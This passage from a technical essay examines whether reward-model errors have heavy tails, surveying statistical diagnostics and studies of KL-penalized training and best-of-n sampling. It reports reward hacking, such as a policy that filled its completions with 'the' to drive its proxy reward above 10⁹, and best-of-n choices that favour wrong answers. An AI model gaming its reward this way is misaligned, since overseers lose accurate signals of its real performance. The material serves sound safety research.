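| Top 10% | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Top 1% | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Top millionth | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The power law, the lognormal and the Weibull nearly coincide at the top 1%. A sample of 10,000 has 100 scores in its top 1%, which gives a standard error of about 0.03. Its top 0.1% has only 10 scores, and the standard error of about 0.1 would hide the lognormal's fall from 0.34 to 0.28. Telling the lognormal from the power law in the top 0.1% would take about 140,000 draws.

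The fall between the top 10% and the top 1% is easier to see, but some power laws also show a drift because they follow an exact power only in the far tail. Ghosh and Resnick simulated 100,000 draws from a tail with α = 2 and a slowly changing extra factor, and no choice of m gave an estimate of α close to 2.

Rácz and colleagues suggest considering other models when the estimate of γ is below 0.3. This rule works for many errors in the Gumbel class but misses those with a large spread. For their example of a lognormal with σ = 2.8, the expected estimate from the top 1% of the sample is 0.95, well above the cutoff.

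An unsettled Hill plot is therefore evidence against a power law, but one should expect it from a lognormal or Weibull error. Kwa and colleagues found such a plot for one reward model's scores and concluded that it gave no evidence of a heavy tail, reasoning that the plot should stabilize if the distribution is heavy-tailed. That reasoning holds for power laws, but their definition of "heavy-tailed" includes lognormal errors, for which the plot need not stabilize.

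The Hill estimator has another weakness for reward models, whose scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 points to every score changes the ratios in H(m), even though the best policy under a KL penalty stays the same. For the power law with α = 3, this shift lowers the expected value of H(m) at the top 1% from 0.33 to 0.13. The logarithm also requires positive scores, so an analyst has to choose a shift whenever the threshold is negative.

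### The sample average of exp(U/β)

A more direct approach is to estimate the normalizer E0[exp(U/β)] by averaging exp(U/β) over n sampled scores. This average has finitely many terms, so it is finite even when the normalizer is infinite. Its logarithm lies between max/β − log n and max/β, where max is the largest score in the sample.

When β is small enough, the largest score dominates the sum, and the logarithm is close to max/β − log n. As a function of t = 1/β, this is a straight line whose slope is the largest score. Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2014), in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*, call this the linearization effect. For an unbounded variable, the straight line comes from the particular sample, not the true MGF. *Convergence to the asymptotic large deviation limit* (2023) uses the onset of linearization to mark where estimates for work and heat stop converging.

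Linearization alone does not show that the MGF is infinite, because it also occurs for 10,000 standard normal draws once β is below about a quarter. As the sample grows, its onset moves differently for different distributions. Rohwer and colleagues show that the value of t where linearization begins rises like √(log n) for normal variables and stays at 1 for an exponential variable with mean 1. They put it at effectively zero for power laws, whose sample averages diverge at every positive t as n increases. The averages also diverge for lognormal and Weibull errors, since divergence requires only that the MGF be infinite.

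The sample average can look as if it has converged even though the true mean is infinite. For the lognormal error and β = 10, the average is typically about 1.20 with 1,000 draws, 1.22 with 10,000 and 1.24 with 100,000. At 10,000 draws, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.007, so an analyst could report 1.22 ± 0.01.

The divergence appears only in much larger samples. With ten million draws, the largest error is typically near 181 and adds about 7 to the average. With 100 million, it is near 274 and adds about 7,700.

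The crossover point explains this timing. The largest score dominates once exp(max/β) exceeds n, that is, once max exceeds β·log n. A typical maximum is the level x that one draw in n exceeds, so log n = log(1/F̄(x)), and the condition becomes x > β·log(1/F̄(x)), which is the definition of being past the crossover. The lognormal's crossover at β = 10 is 152, and one draw in 3.9 million exceeds it. A sample smaller than that will usually give a stable average that reflects only the errors below the crossover.

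The standard error becomes unreliable at a smaller t than the average does. The variance of exp(tU) involves the MGF at 2t, so Rohwer and colleagues allow the ordinary standard error formula only up to half the t at which linearization begins. For an error with no MGF, the true variance is infinite at every positive t.

### Exponential quantile plots and mean-excess plots

An exponential quantile plot works better. It plots the i-th largest of n scores against log(n/i), which estimates the hazard function R at that score. The plot is a straight line for exponential errors and bends downward for normal errors. For lognormal and Weibull errors, it eventually bends upward, with a slope that increases without limit.

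Adding the line of slope β through the origin to the same plot shows the crossover, because any score above that line satisfies x > β·R(x). Weibull errors follow the curve (log(n/i))². For β = 10, this curve crosses the line at log(n/i) = 10, so a sample needs about 22,000 draws to reach the crossing.

The last few points on the plot are unreliable. For a continuous error, the value of R at the largest draw varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 1.3 nats, so one score far above the line is weak evidence. Plotting the logarithms of the scores, as Rácz and colleagues do in their quantile plot, tests for power laws instead. On that plot, lognormal and Weibull errors bend downward, which an analyst could mistake for a light tail.

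At high thresholds u, a mean-excess plot of M(u) is flat for exponential errors, falls for normal errors, and rises for lognormal errors and for Weibull errors with shape below 1. Ghosh and Resnick made such a plot for 100,000 draws from the lognormal with σ = 1. The fitted slope corresponded to γ = 0.25, and to 0.21 when they moved closer to the tail, though the true γ is 0. They consider this a difficult case because the data at first resemble a power law. Mistaking a lognormal for a power law does little harm when assessing a KL penalty, because both lack an MGF.

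The terminology can undo this advantage. *Detecting tail behavior* (Das and Ghosh, 2015) constructs confidence bounds for mean-excess plots and classifies a variable as heavy-tailed only if γ is above 0. The lognormal is therefore "light-tailed", because it belongs to the Gumbel class, where γ is 0. After the rescaling that the paper's theory requires, the plot for any distribution in that class tends to a horizontal line.

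A mean excess plot can also rise when the tail is only exponential. Suppose that 90% of errors are exponential with mean 1 and the other 10% are exponential with mean 3. The mean excess rises from 1.2 at zero to about 2.5 at a threshold of 5, which one error in 40 exceeds. It then levels off at 3, and the KL-penalized problem has an optimum for every β above 3. The plot is least reliable at the high thresholds where this leveling would appear. Ghosh and Resnick left out at least the 150 highest points of their lognormal sample when fitting lines, because each of those points averages only a few excesses.

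The Pickands estimator avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero, because it uses only differences between scores:

γ̂ = log( (X₍ₘ₎ − X₍₂ₘ₎) / (X₍₂ₘ₎ − X₍₄ₘ₎) ) / log 2

When m is 1% of a very large sample, the Pickands estimator gives about 0.26 for both the lognormal and the Weibull, 0 for the exponential and −0.15 for the normal. The true index γ is 0 in all four cases, so the nonzero values are bias, but here their signs correctly separate the tails heavier than exponential from the lighter normal tail. The estimator's standard error near γ = 0 is about 1.8/√m, so distinguishing 0.26 from 0 requires m near 200, and therefore a sample of about 20,000.

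### Estimating the Weibull tail index

The Weibull tail coefficient θ is the reciprocal of the tail's shape parameter, so it is ½ for a normal error and 1 for an exponential or gamma error. An MGF exists if θ is below 1 but not if it is above 1. At θ = 1 an MGF may or may not exist, since an exponential error has one and an error with tail exp(−x/log x) does not.

*Comparison of Weibull tail-coefficient estimators* (Gardes and Girard, 2011) obtains θ from the Hill estimator. The simplest version multiplies H(m) by log(n/m), which cancels the drift toward zero. For the Weibull error, it gives about 1.7 at the top 1% instead of the true 2. A refined version divides H(m) by the value expected from an exponential sample at the same depth. In the table above, this is 0.37 divided by 0.18, which gives 2 when the unrounded values are used.

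The estimate of θ converges slowly for errors that are not exactly Weibull. The best possible rate for normal and gamma errors is about 1/log n, so increasing the sample from 1,000 to a million only halves the estimation error. The square of a normal variable has θ = 1 and an MGF, but the refined estimate of θ at the top 1% is about 1.2. *Improvements in the estimation of the Weibull tail coefficient* (2023) compares newer estimators by simulation.

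Lognormal errors have no finite θ. With σ = 1, the refined estimate is about 1.9 at the top 1% and 2.4 at the top 0.01%. Both values are above 1, which correctly indicates that the MGF does not exist. With σ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.19 at the top 1%, which wrongly suggests a tail much thinner than that of a normal distribution. It would exceed 1 only at thresholds so high that about one draw in 10⁸⁵ exceeds them.

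### Diagnostics on the weights exp(U/β)

Importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution by weighting draws from another. Estimating the tilted policy's behavior from base-policy samples is importance sampling with weights w = exp(U/β), so the diagnostics for that method apply directly.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative. It is much smaller than the actual number of draws if a few weights dominate. For the lognormal error and β = 10, it is typically about 7,500 out of 10,000, which most analysts would consider healthy, even though the tilted policy whose averages these weights are meant to estimate does not exist.

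Vehtari and colleagues fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights (the top 3√n when n is above 225). The distribution's shape parameter, k̂, is unrelated to the Weibull k. Values below ½ indicate that the weights have finite variance, and values of 1 or more indicate that their mean is infinite. They recommend a warning when k̂ is above 0.7, where they found convergence too slow to be practical.

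This diagnostic examines the right quantity, because the mean weight is the normalizer. Since log w = U/β, the Hill estimator applied to the weights equals the sample mean excess of U divided by β, so it exceeds 1 when the mean excess exceeds β. The fitted k̂ behaves similarly. With an exponential error of mean 1 and β = 10, the weights follow a power law with k = 0.1 at every threshold.

For the lognormal error and β = 10, k̂ would be roughly 0.6 with 10,000 draws and 0.8 with a million. Only the second value is high enough to count as a warning, and even it suggests a finite mean. A k̂ that keeps rising with the sample size is a better sign of a missing MGF than any single value, though detecting the rise takes samples of very different sizes. With σ = 0.1 and 10,000 draws, k̂ is about −0.1, the value expected from a bounded variable.

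### How deep a sample reaches

The largest of n draws typically lies where the hazard function R is about log n. A sample of a million therefore describes the tail to a depth of about 14 nats, and doubling that depth requires squaring the number of draws. An optimizer can reach much deeper, since a KL limit of 10 nats allows a policy to place 1% of its outputs in a set that the base policy produces with probability exp(−1,000).

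Any statement about errors at that depth is an extrapolation, and small differences in the fitted tail can change it enormously. One draw in a million exceeds 191 for the Weibull error and 116 for the lognormal. At a depth of 1,000 nats, those levels rise to one million and about 2 × 10¹⁹. If the reward model capped the Weibull error at 300, the penalized problem would have a finite optimum, but about 97% of million-draw samples would contain no error large enough for the cap to affect.

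Kruse and colleagues likewise find that limited financial data rarely allow an analyst who has chosen one heavy-tailed model to rule out the others with confidence. Statisticians can collect more data, but no feasible number of draws reaches 1,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues also consider sampling inefficient for studying the extreme tail, and they supplement it with a direct search for token sequences that the reward model scores highly.

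## What measurements and training runs on reward models show

In July 2024, Kwa and colleagues published the first direct test of whether reward-model scores have heavy tails, alongside their theorems. They examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B.

Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model, had written from five random starting tokens. Pythia's scores for the random sequences looked approximately normal. The table gives Kwa and colleagues' interpretation of the Starling plots, and the last column adds what each plot can show about the relevant tails.

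| Plot | Random tokens | Llama's texts | Use for lognormal and Weibull tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | one peak, slight right skew | left skew | very little |
| Normal probability plot | tails heavier than normal | roughly normal | can't separate them from exponential tails |
| Exponential probability plot | unclear, with one outlier | bends downward | tests for them directly |
| Hill plot | near 0.20 over part of its range | never settles | none, since it tests for power laws |

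The exponential plot is the most informative of the four. For Llama's texts, it bends as expected for a light tail, which is evidence against a lognormal or stretched-exponential tail over the range sampled. For random tokens, the plot is inconclusive because of a single outlier.

The Hill estimate of 0.20 is little evidence of a power law. A power law with α = 5 would give that value, but an exponential error with mean 1 gives nearly the same value, about 0.18, at the top 1% of a large sample.

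Kwa and colleagues put more weight on Llama's texts, because a language model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens. However, 16,000 texts describe the tail only to a depth of about 10 nats. The sample also pools thousands of different openings, whereas RLHF compares the new and base policies prompt by prompt. Pooling could hide a heavy tail that occurs on only a few prompts. It can also make tails look heavier than they are on individual prompts, because a mixture of normal distributions with different variances has thicker tails than a single normal distribution with the same overall variance.

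### A search beyond the sample

To look deeper, Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for 133-token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.2377, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70. Suppose that a policy produces this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its divergence is

KL ≈ 0.01·(log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats

The paper reports the resulting gain in mean reward as 0.0257, but its expression, 0.01·(2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.0190. The reported gain would be correct if Llama's average reward were −0.3329 instead of 0.3329. A lost minus sign is the likely explanation, because the paper's formula for the divergence has the same error, subtracting 1,339.70 instead of adding it.

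Both gains are tiny for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Keeping only the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's texts would produce the same divergence, and it would raise the mean score by nearly five standard deviations if scores are normally distributed.

A sequence this improbable is worth exploiting only if β is about 0.002 or lower. Exponential tilting multiplies its probability, relative to that of an average text, by about exp(2.57/β), and this factor has to offset a base probability of exp(−1,340). With β = 0.1, the sequence would need to score about 134 points above average, and the search found no score close to that.

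This result doesn't rule out a heavy tail. If the sequence has many variants with similar scores, their combined base probability is higher than the sequence's alone, so a policy could exploit the group at a lower KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they searched only a small part of the space and that a stronger search might find higher scores.

### Many answers to one prompt

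More recent papers have sampled many answers to the same prompt, usually to decide how many are worth drawing. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) plots Tülu 3 reward scores for 1,024 answers to each of nine grade-school math problems. The scores form two clusters, each roughly normal, and two other reward models gave the same pattern. The paper suggests that the normal shape may come from the central limit theorem, because a network adds up a very large number of terms. Even if it does, the theorem describes the far tail poorly, as it does for products of many factors.

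*BEACON* (2025) also found roughly normal scores for individual questions, using a Nemotron reward model, though some questions gave skewed distributions or outliers.

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fits a normal curve to only the top 20% of Skywork reward scores on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The fit was close in all nine additional examples, even though the rest of each distribution was skewed or had several peaks. This is evidence against a tail heavier than exponential, at least up to the highest scores in the sample. It does not prove that the tail is normal, because a normal curve whose mean lies far below the cutoff is almost exponential above it.

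The deepest of these samples has 8,192 answers per prompt, which reaches about 9 nats. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports skewness between −0.75 and −0.22 for four such prompts, chosen without regard to their rewards. Negative skewness mostly reflects a long lower tail and gives little information about the upper one. These scores also come from the "gold" reward model, which stands in for the true value V in that paper's experiments.

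*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) is only an apparent exception, because it defines "heavy-tailed" differently. It estimates tail heaviness separately for each prompt and uses the estimate to adjust how cautiously it selects an answer. It first rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1, and calls a distribution heavy-tailed if many answers score close to the maximum. In its model, 10% of answers might lie within 0.001 of the maximum in a heavy-tailed case, but only one in a billion in a light-tailed case. These rewards are all bounded, so they have an MGF.

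### The tail of the reward and the tail of the error

These measurements describe the proxy reward U, not the error X. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed reward as a strong indication of a light-tailed error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used earlier supports this inference if the true value has a light lower tail. A heavy-tailed reward is weaker evidence of a heavy-tailed error, because the heavy tail may come from the true value, as it could for a trading agent's profits.

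If the true value is bounded, the two tails are almost the same. Suppose that a correct answer is worth a points and an incorrect one 0. The error is then U for incorrect answers and U − a for correct ones, so

F̄_U(x + a) ≤ F̄_X(x) ≤ F̄_U(x)

where F̄_U and F̄_X are the tail functions of U and X. It follows that X has an MGF exactly when U has one. Reward scores have no natural unit of correctness, so the choice of a is arbitrary, but it does not affect this conclusion.

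For tasks with checkable answers, measuring the reward's tail therefore works as well as measuring the error's tail for determining whether the penalized problem has an optimum. Determining whether the highest-scoring answers are correct requires knowing V.

### Scores of correct and incorrect answers

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, come closest to measuring the error itself. They took 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a language model and a mathematics or programming problem, scored them with six reward models, and separated the correct answers from the incorrect ones. An incorrect answer has V = 0, so its score is entirely error.

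They fitted nine families of distributions to the scores of Pythia-12B's answers to problems from MATH, a competition-mathematics benchmark. Two of the families include distributions with finite moments but no moment-generating function. Johnson's SU distribution, obtained by applying the hyperbolic sine to a normal variable, has lognormal tails, and the generalized normal family includes stretched exponentials.

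For correct answers scored by the RAMO reward model, a goodness-of-fit test accepted a skewed Student t-distribution in 81% of cases, a skewed normal in 74%, Johnson's SU in 67% and an ordinary normal in 47%. These rates cannot classify the tail, because the skewed t and Johnson's SU lack an MGF and the skewed normal has one, yet all three can take nearly the same shape where most of the scores lie.

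Yano and colleagues tabulate the skewness of incorrect answers' scores for 18 combinations of reward model and dataset. It is at most 0.41, compared with 2 for an exponential distribution. A strongly skewed error is therefore unlikely in these settings, but a mildly skewed one is still possible, such as a lognormal with σ = 0.1, whose skewness is 0.30.

Differences in variance turned out to matter more. In about 71% of cases, correct answers scored higher on average but incorrect answers varied more. If both groups of scores are normal, the highest-scoring incorrect answer then catches up with the highest-scoring correct one when n is roughly

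exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group, with c for correct and w for wrong. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B gave means of 6.4 and 2.5 and standard deviations of about 1.5 and 2.7. With these figures, the formula puts the turning point near n = 125.

Best-of-n can therefore start to favor wrong answers even when every score distribution is normal, so a decline in quality under heavy optimization is not by itself evidence of a heavy tail. With the same Skywork model, accuracy over all problems rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192, but on the problems that Yano and colleagues classify as reward hacking, it fell from 16% to 5%. The figures for n = 8,192 are less reliable than those for n = 32 because, with only 10,000 stored answers to draw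 from, the selection usually depends on a handful of top-scoring answers.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested the top scores more directly. For each prompt, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 with the average accuracy for that prompt. They did this for all 65 pairings of 13 reward models with five tasks. The top answers were less accurate than average in six pairings, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

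One of the six was Starling-7B, apparently the same model whose scores for Llama's texts had looked light-tailed in 2024. On MBPP+, choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random. The two findings are compatible because they concern different texts and because a light tail does not guarantee that high-scoring answers are good.

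Gui and colleagues also tested what predicts where a limit on n would improve accuracy on held-out prompts. They measured each predictor by the chance that it ranks a combination that benefits above one that does not, so guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.98 for the accuracy of the top four answers, 0.97 for ordinary ranking accuracy, and only 0.36 for the spread of the upper scores, which requires no knowledge of V. In these data the shape of the reward's tail did not usefully predict which cases would benefit from a limit, although only nine of the 130 test cases did.

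With 32 answers per prompt, this test reaches a depth of only 3.5 nats. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool of answers can guarantee that an n larger than the pool is safe, because a rare heavy-tailed component can determine the limit.

They recommend plotting the logarithm of the tail function for incorrect answers' scores. The slope of this plot is minus the hazard rate of the error when V = 0, so the plot would show whether that rate is falling toward zero. With 10,000 answers per problem, it could reach about 9 nats.

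None of these measurements covers the reward error in open-ended tasks such as giving helpful advice. Those tasks have no answer key, so researchers usually substitute a stronger reward model's scores for the true value, and that model has errors of its own.

### Training with artificial heavy tails

Experimenters can avoid this problem in training runs by adding a known error to the reward. Kwa and colleagues took a reward model based on Pythia 1B, treated its score as the true value, and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained Pythia 1B on the sum, adjusting β to keep the KL divergence near a target.

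Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later, its completions were full of the word, and the proxy reward exceeded 10⁹. This error was unusually easy to find because the policy could increase it one word at a time. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this outcome, and they do not claim that the outcome is inevitable.

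Zhang and colleagues varied both the tail and the penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, already fine-tuned on dialogues, for up to 1,500 steps with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. A small reward model based on Qwen2.5-0.5B supplied the training scores. Every ten steps, a stronger Skywork reward model, not used in training, evaluated the policy on 128 held-out prompts.

Zhang and colleagues standardized the training scores using the mean and spread under the base policy, then raised them to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10, keeping the sign. If a score has a normal tail, the powers 6, 8 and 10 give Weibull-type tails with shape ⅓, ¼ and ⅕, none of which has an MGF. They do not claim that the original scores are heavy-tailed.

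The rise and collapse of the evaluator's score mentioned earlier occurred with the KL penalty (β = 1) and the three higher powers, while the training reward generally kept rising. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the evaluator's score mostly rose and then leveled off. This agrees with the theorem that a Rényi budget limits the mean of a sub-Weibull reward.

The runs do not isolate the effect of the tail, however, because powering also changes the scale of the reward. For a standard normal score, the standard deviation after powering is:

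| Power | Standard deviation of the reward | β = 1 as a fraction of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 102 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 1,424 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 25,588 | 0.00004 |

A fixed β of 1 is therefore a far weaker penalty at the higher powers. At power 8 the crossover point is near 2, and about one in seven base-policy outputs exceeds it. Even a bounded reward could far outweigh the penalty. If the original score could not exceed three standard deviations, the largest powered reward would still be 3⁸ = 6,561, and a policy could produce only outputs near that maximum with a KL divergence of about 7 nats from the base policy. A KL run on the unpowered reward with β near 0.0007 would help show how much of the collapse comes from scale alone.

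GRPO further complicates the comparison. It usually subtracts each group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If these runs kept this standardization, it removed most of the change in scale, but it also limited the influence of extreme rewards, because no standardized reward can exceed about 1.7 in a group of four answers, the size used here. The collapse would then have to come from how raising rewards to a power changes the relative rewards within a group, rather than from an infinite normalizer.

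The comparison between penalties has a similar weakness. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so these penalties are at least as strong as the KL penalty at the same β. Some of the Rényi runs' stability may therefore come from the policy staying closer to the base policy.

In a second check, Zhang and colleagues added Weibull noise with shape parameters from 0.2 to 0.5, this time without raising the scores to a power. They again used β = 1, with Rényi penalties of orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. At every noise shape, the evaluator's score typically rose and then leveled off. The reported results include no KL runs, so we cannot tell from them whether KL would have done worse.

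The noise also has mean zero for every output, and its standard deviation ranges from about 4.5 times its scale parameter at shape 0.5 to about 1,900 times at shape 0.2. If the noise is redrawn each time an output is scored, every output's expected reward stays the same, and so does the penalized objective. In that case, the check tests whether training still works with very noisy rewards, and the policy has no persistent error to exploit. A reward model's errors are persistent, since it gives the same text the same score each time.

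Heavy tails can also arise without any artificial change to the reward, because optimizing against a reward model can itself produce extreme scores.
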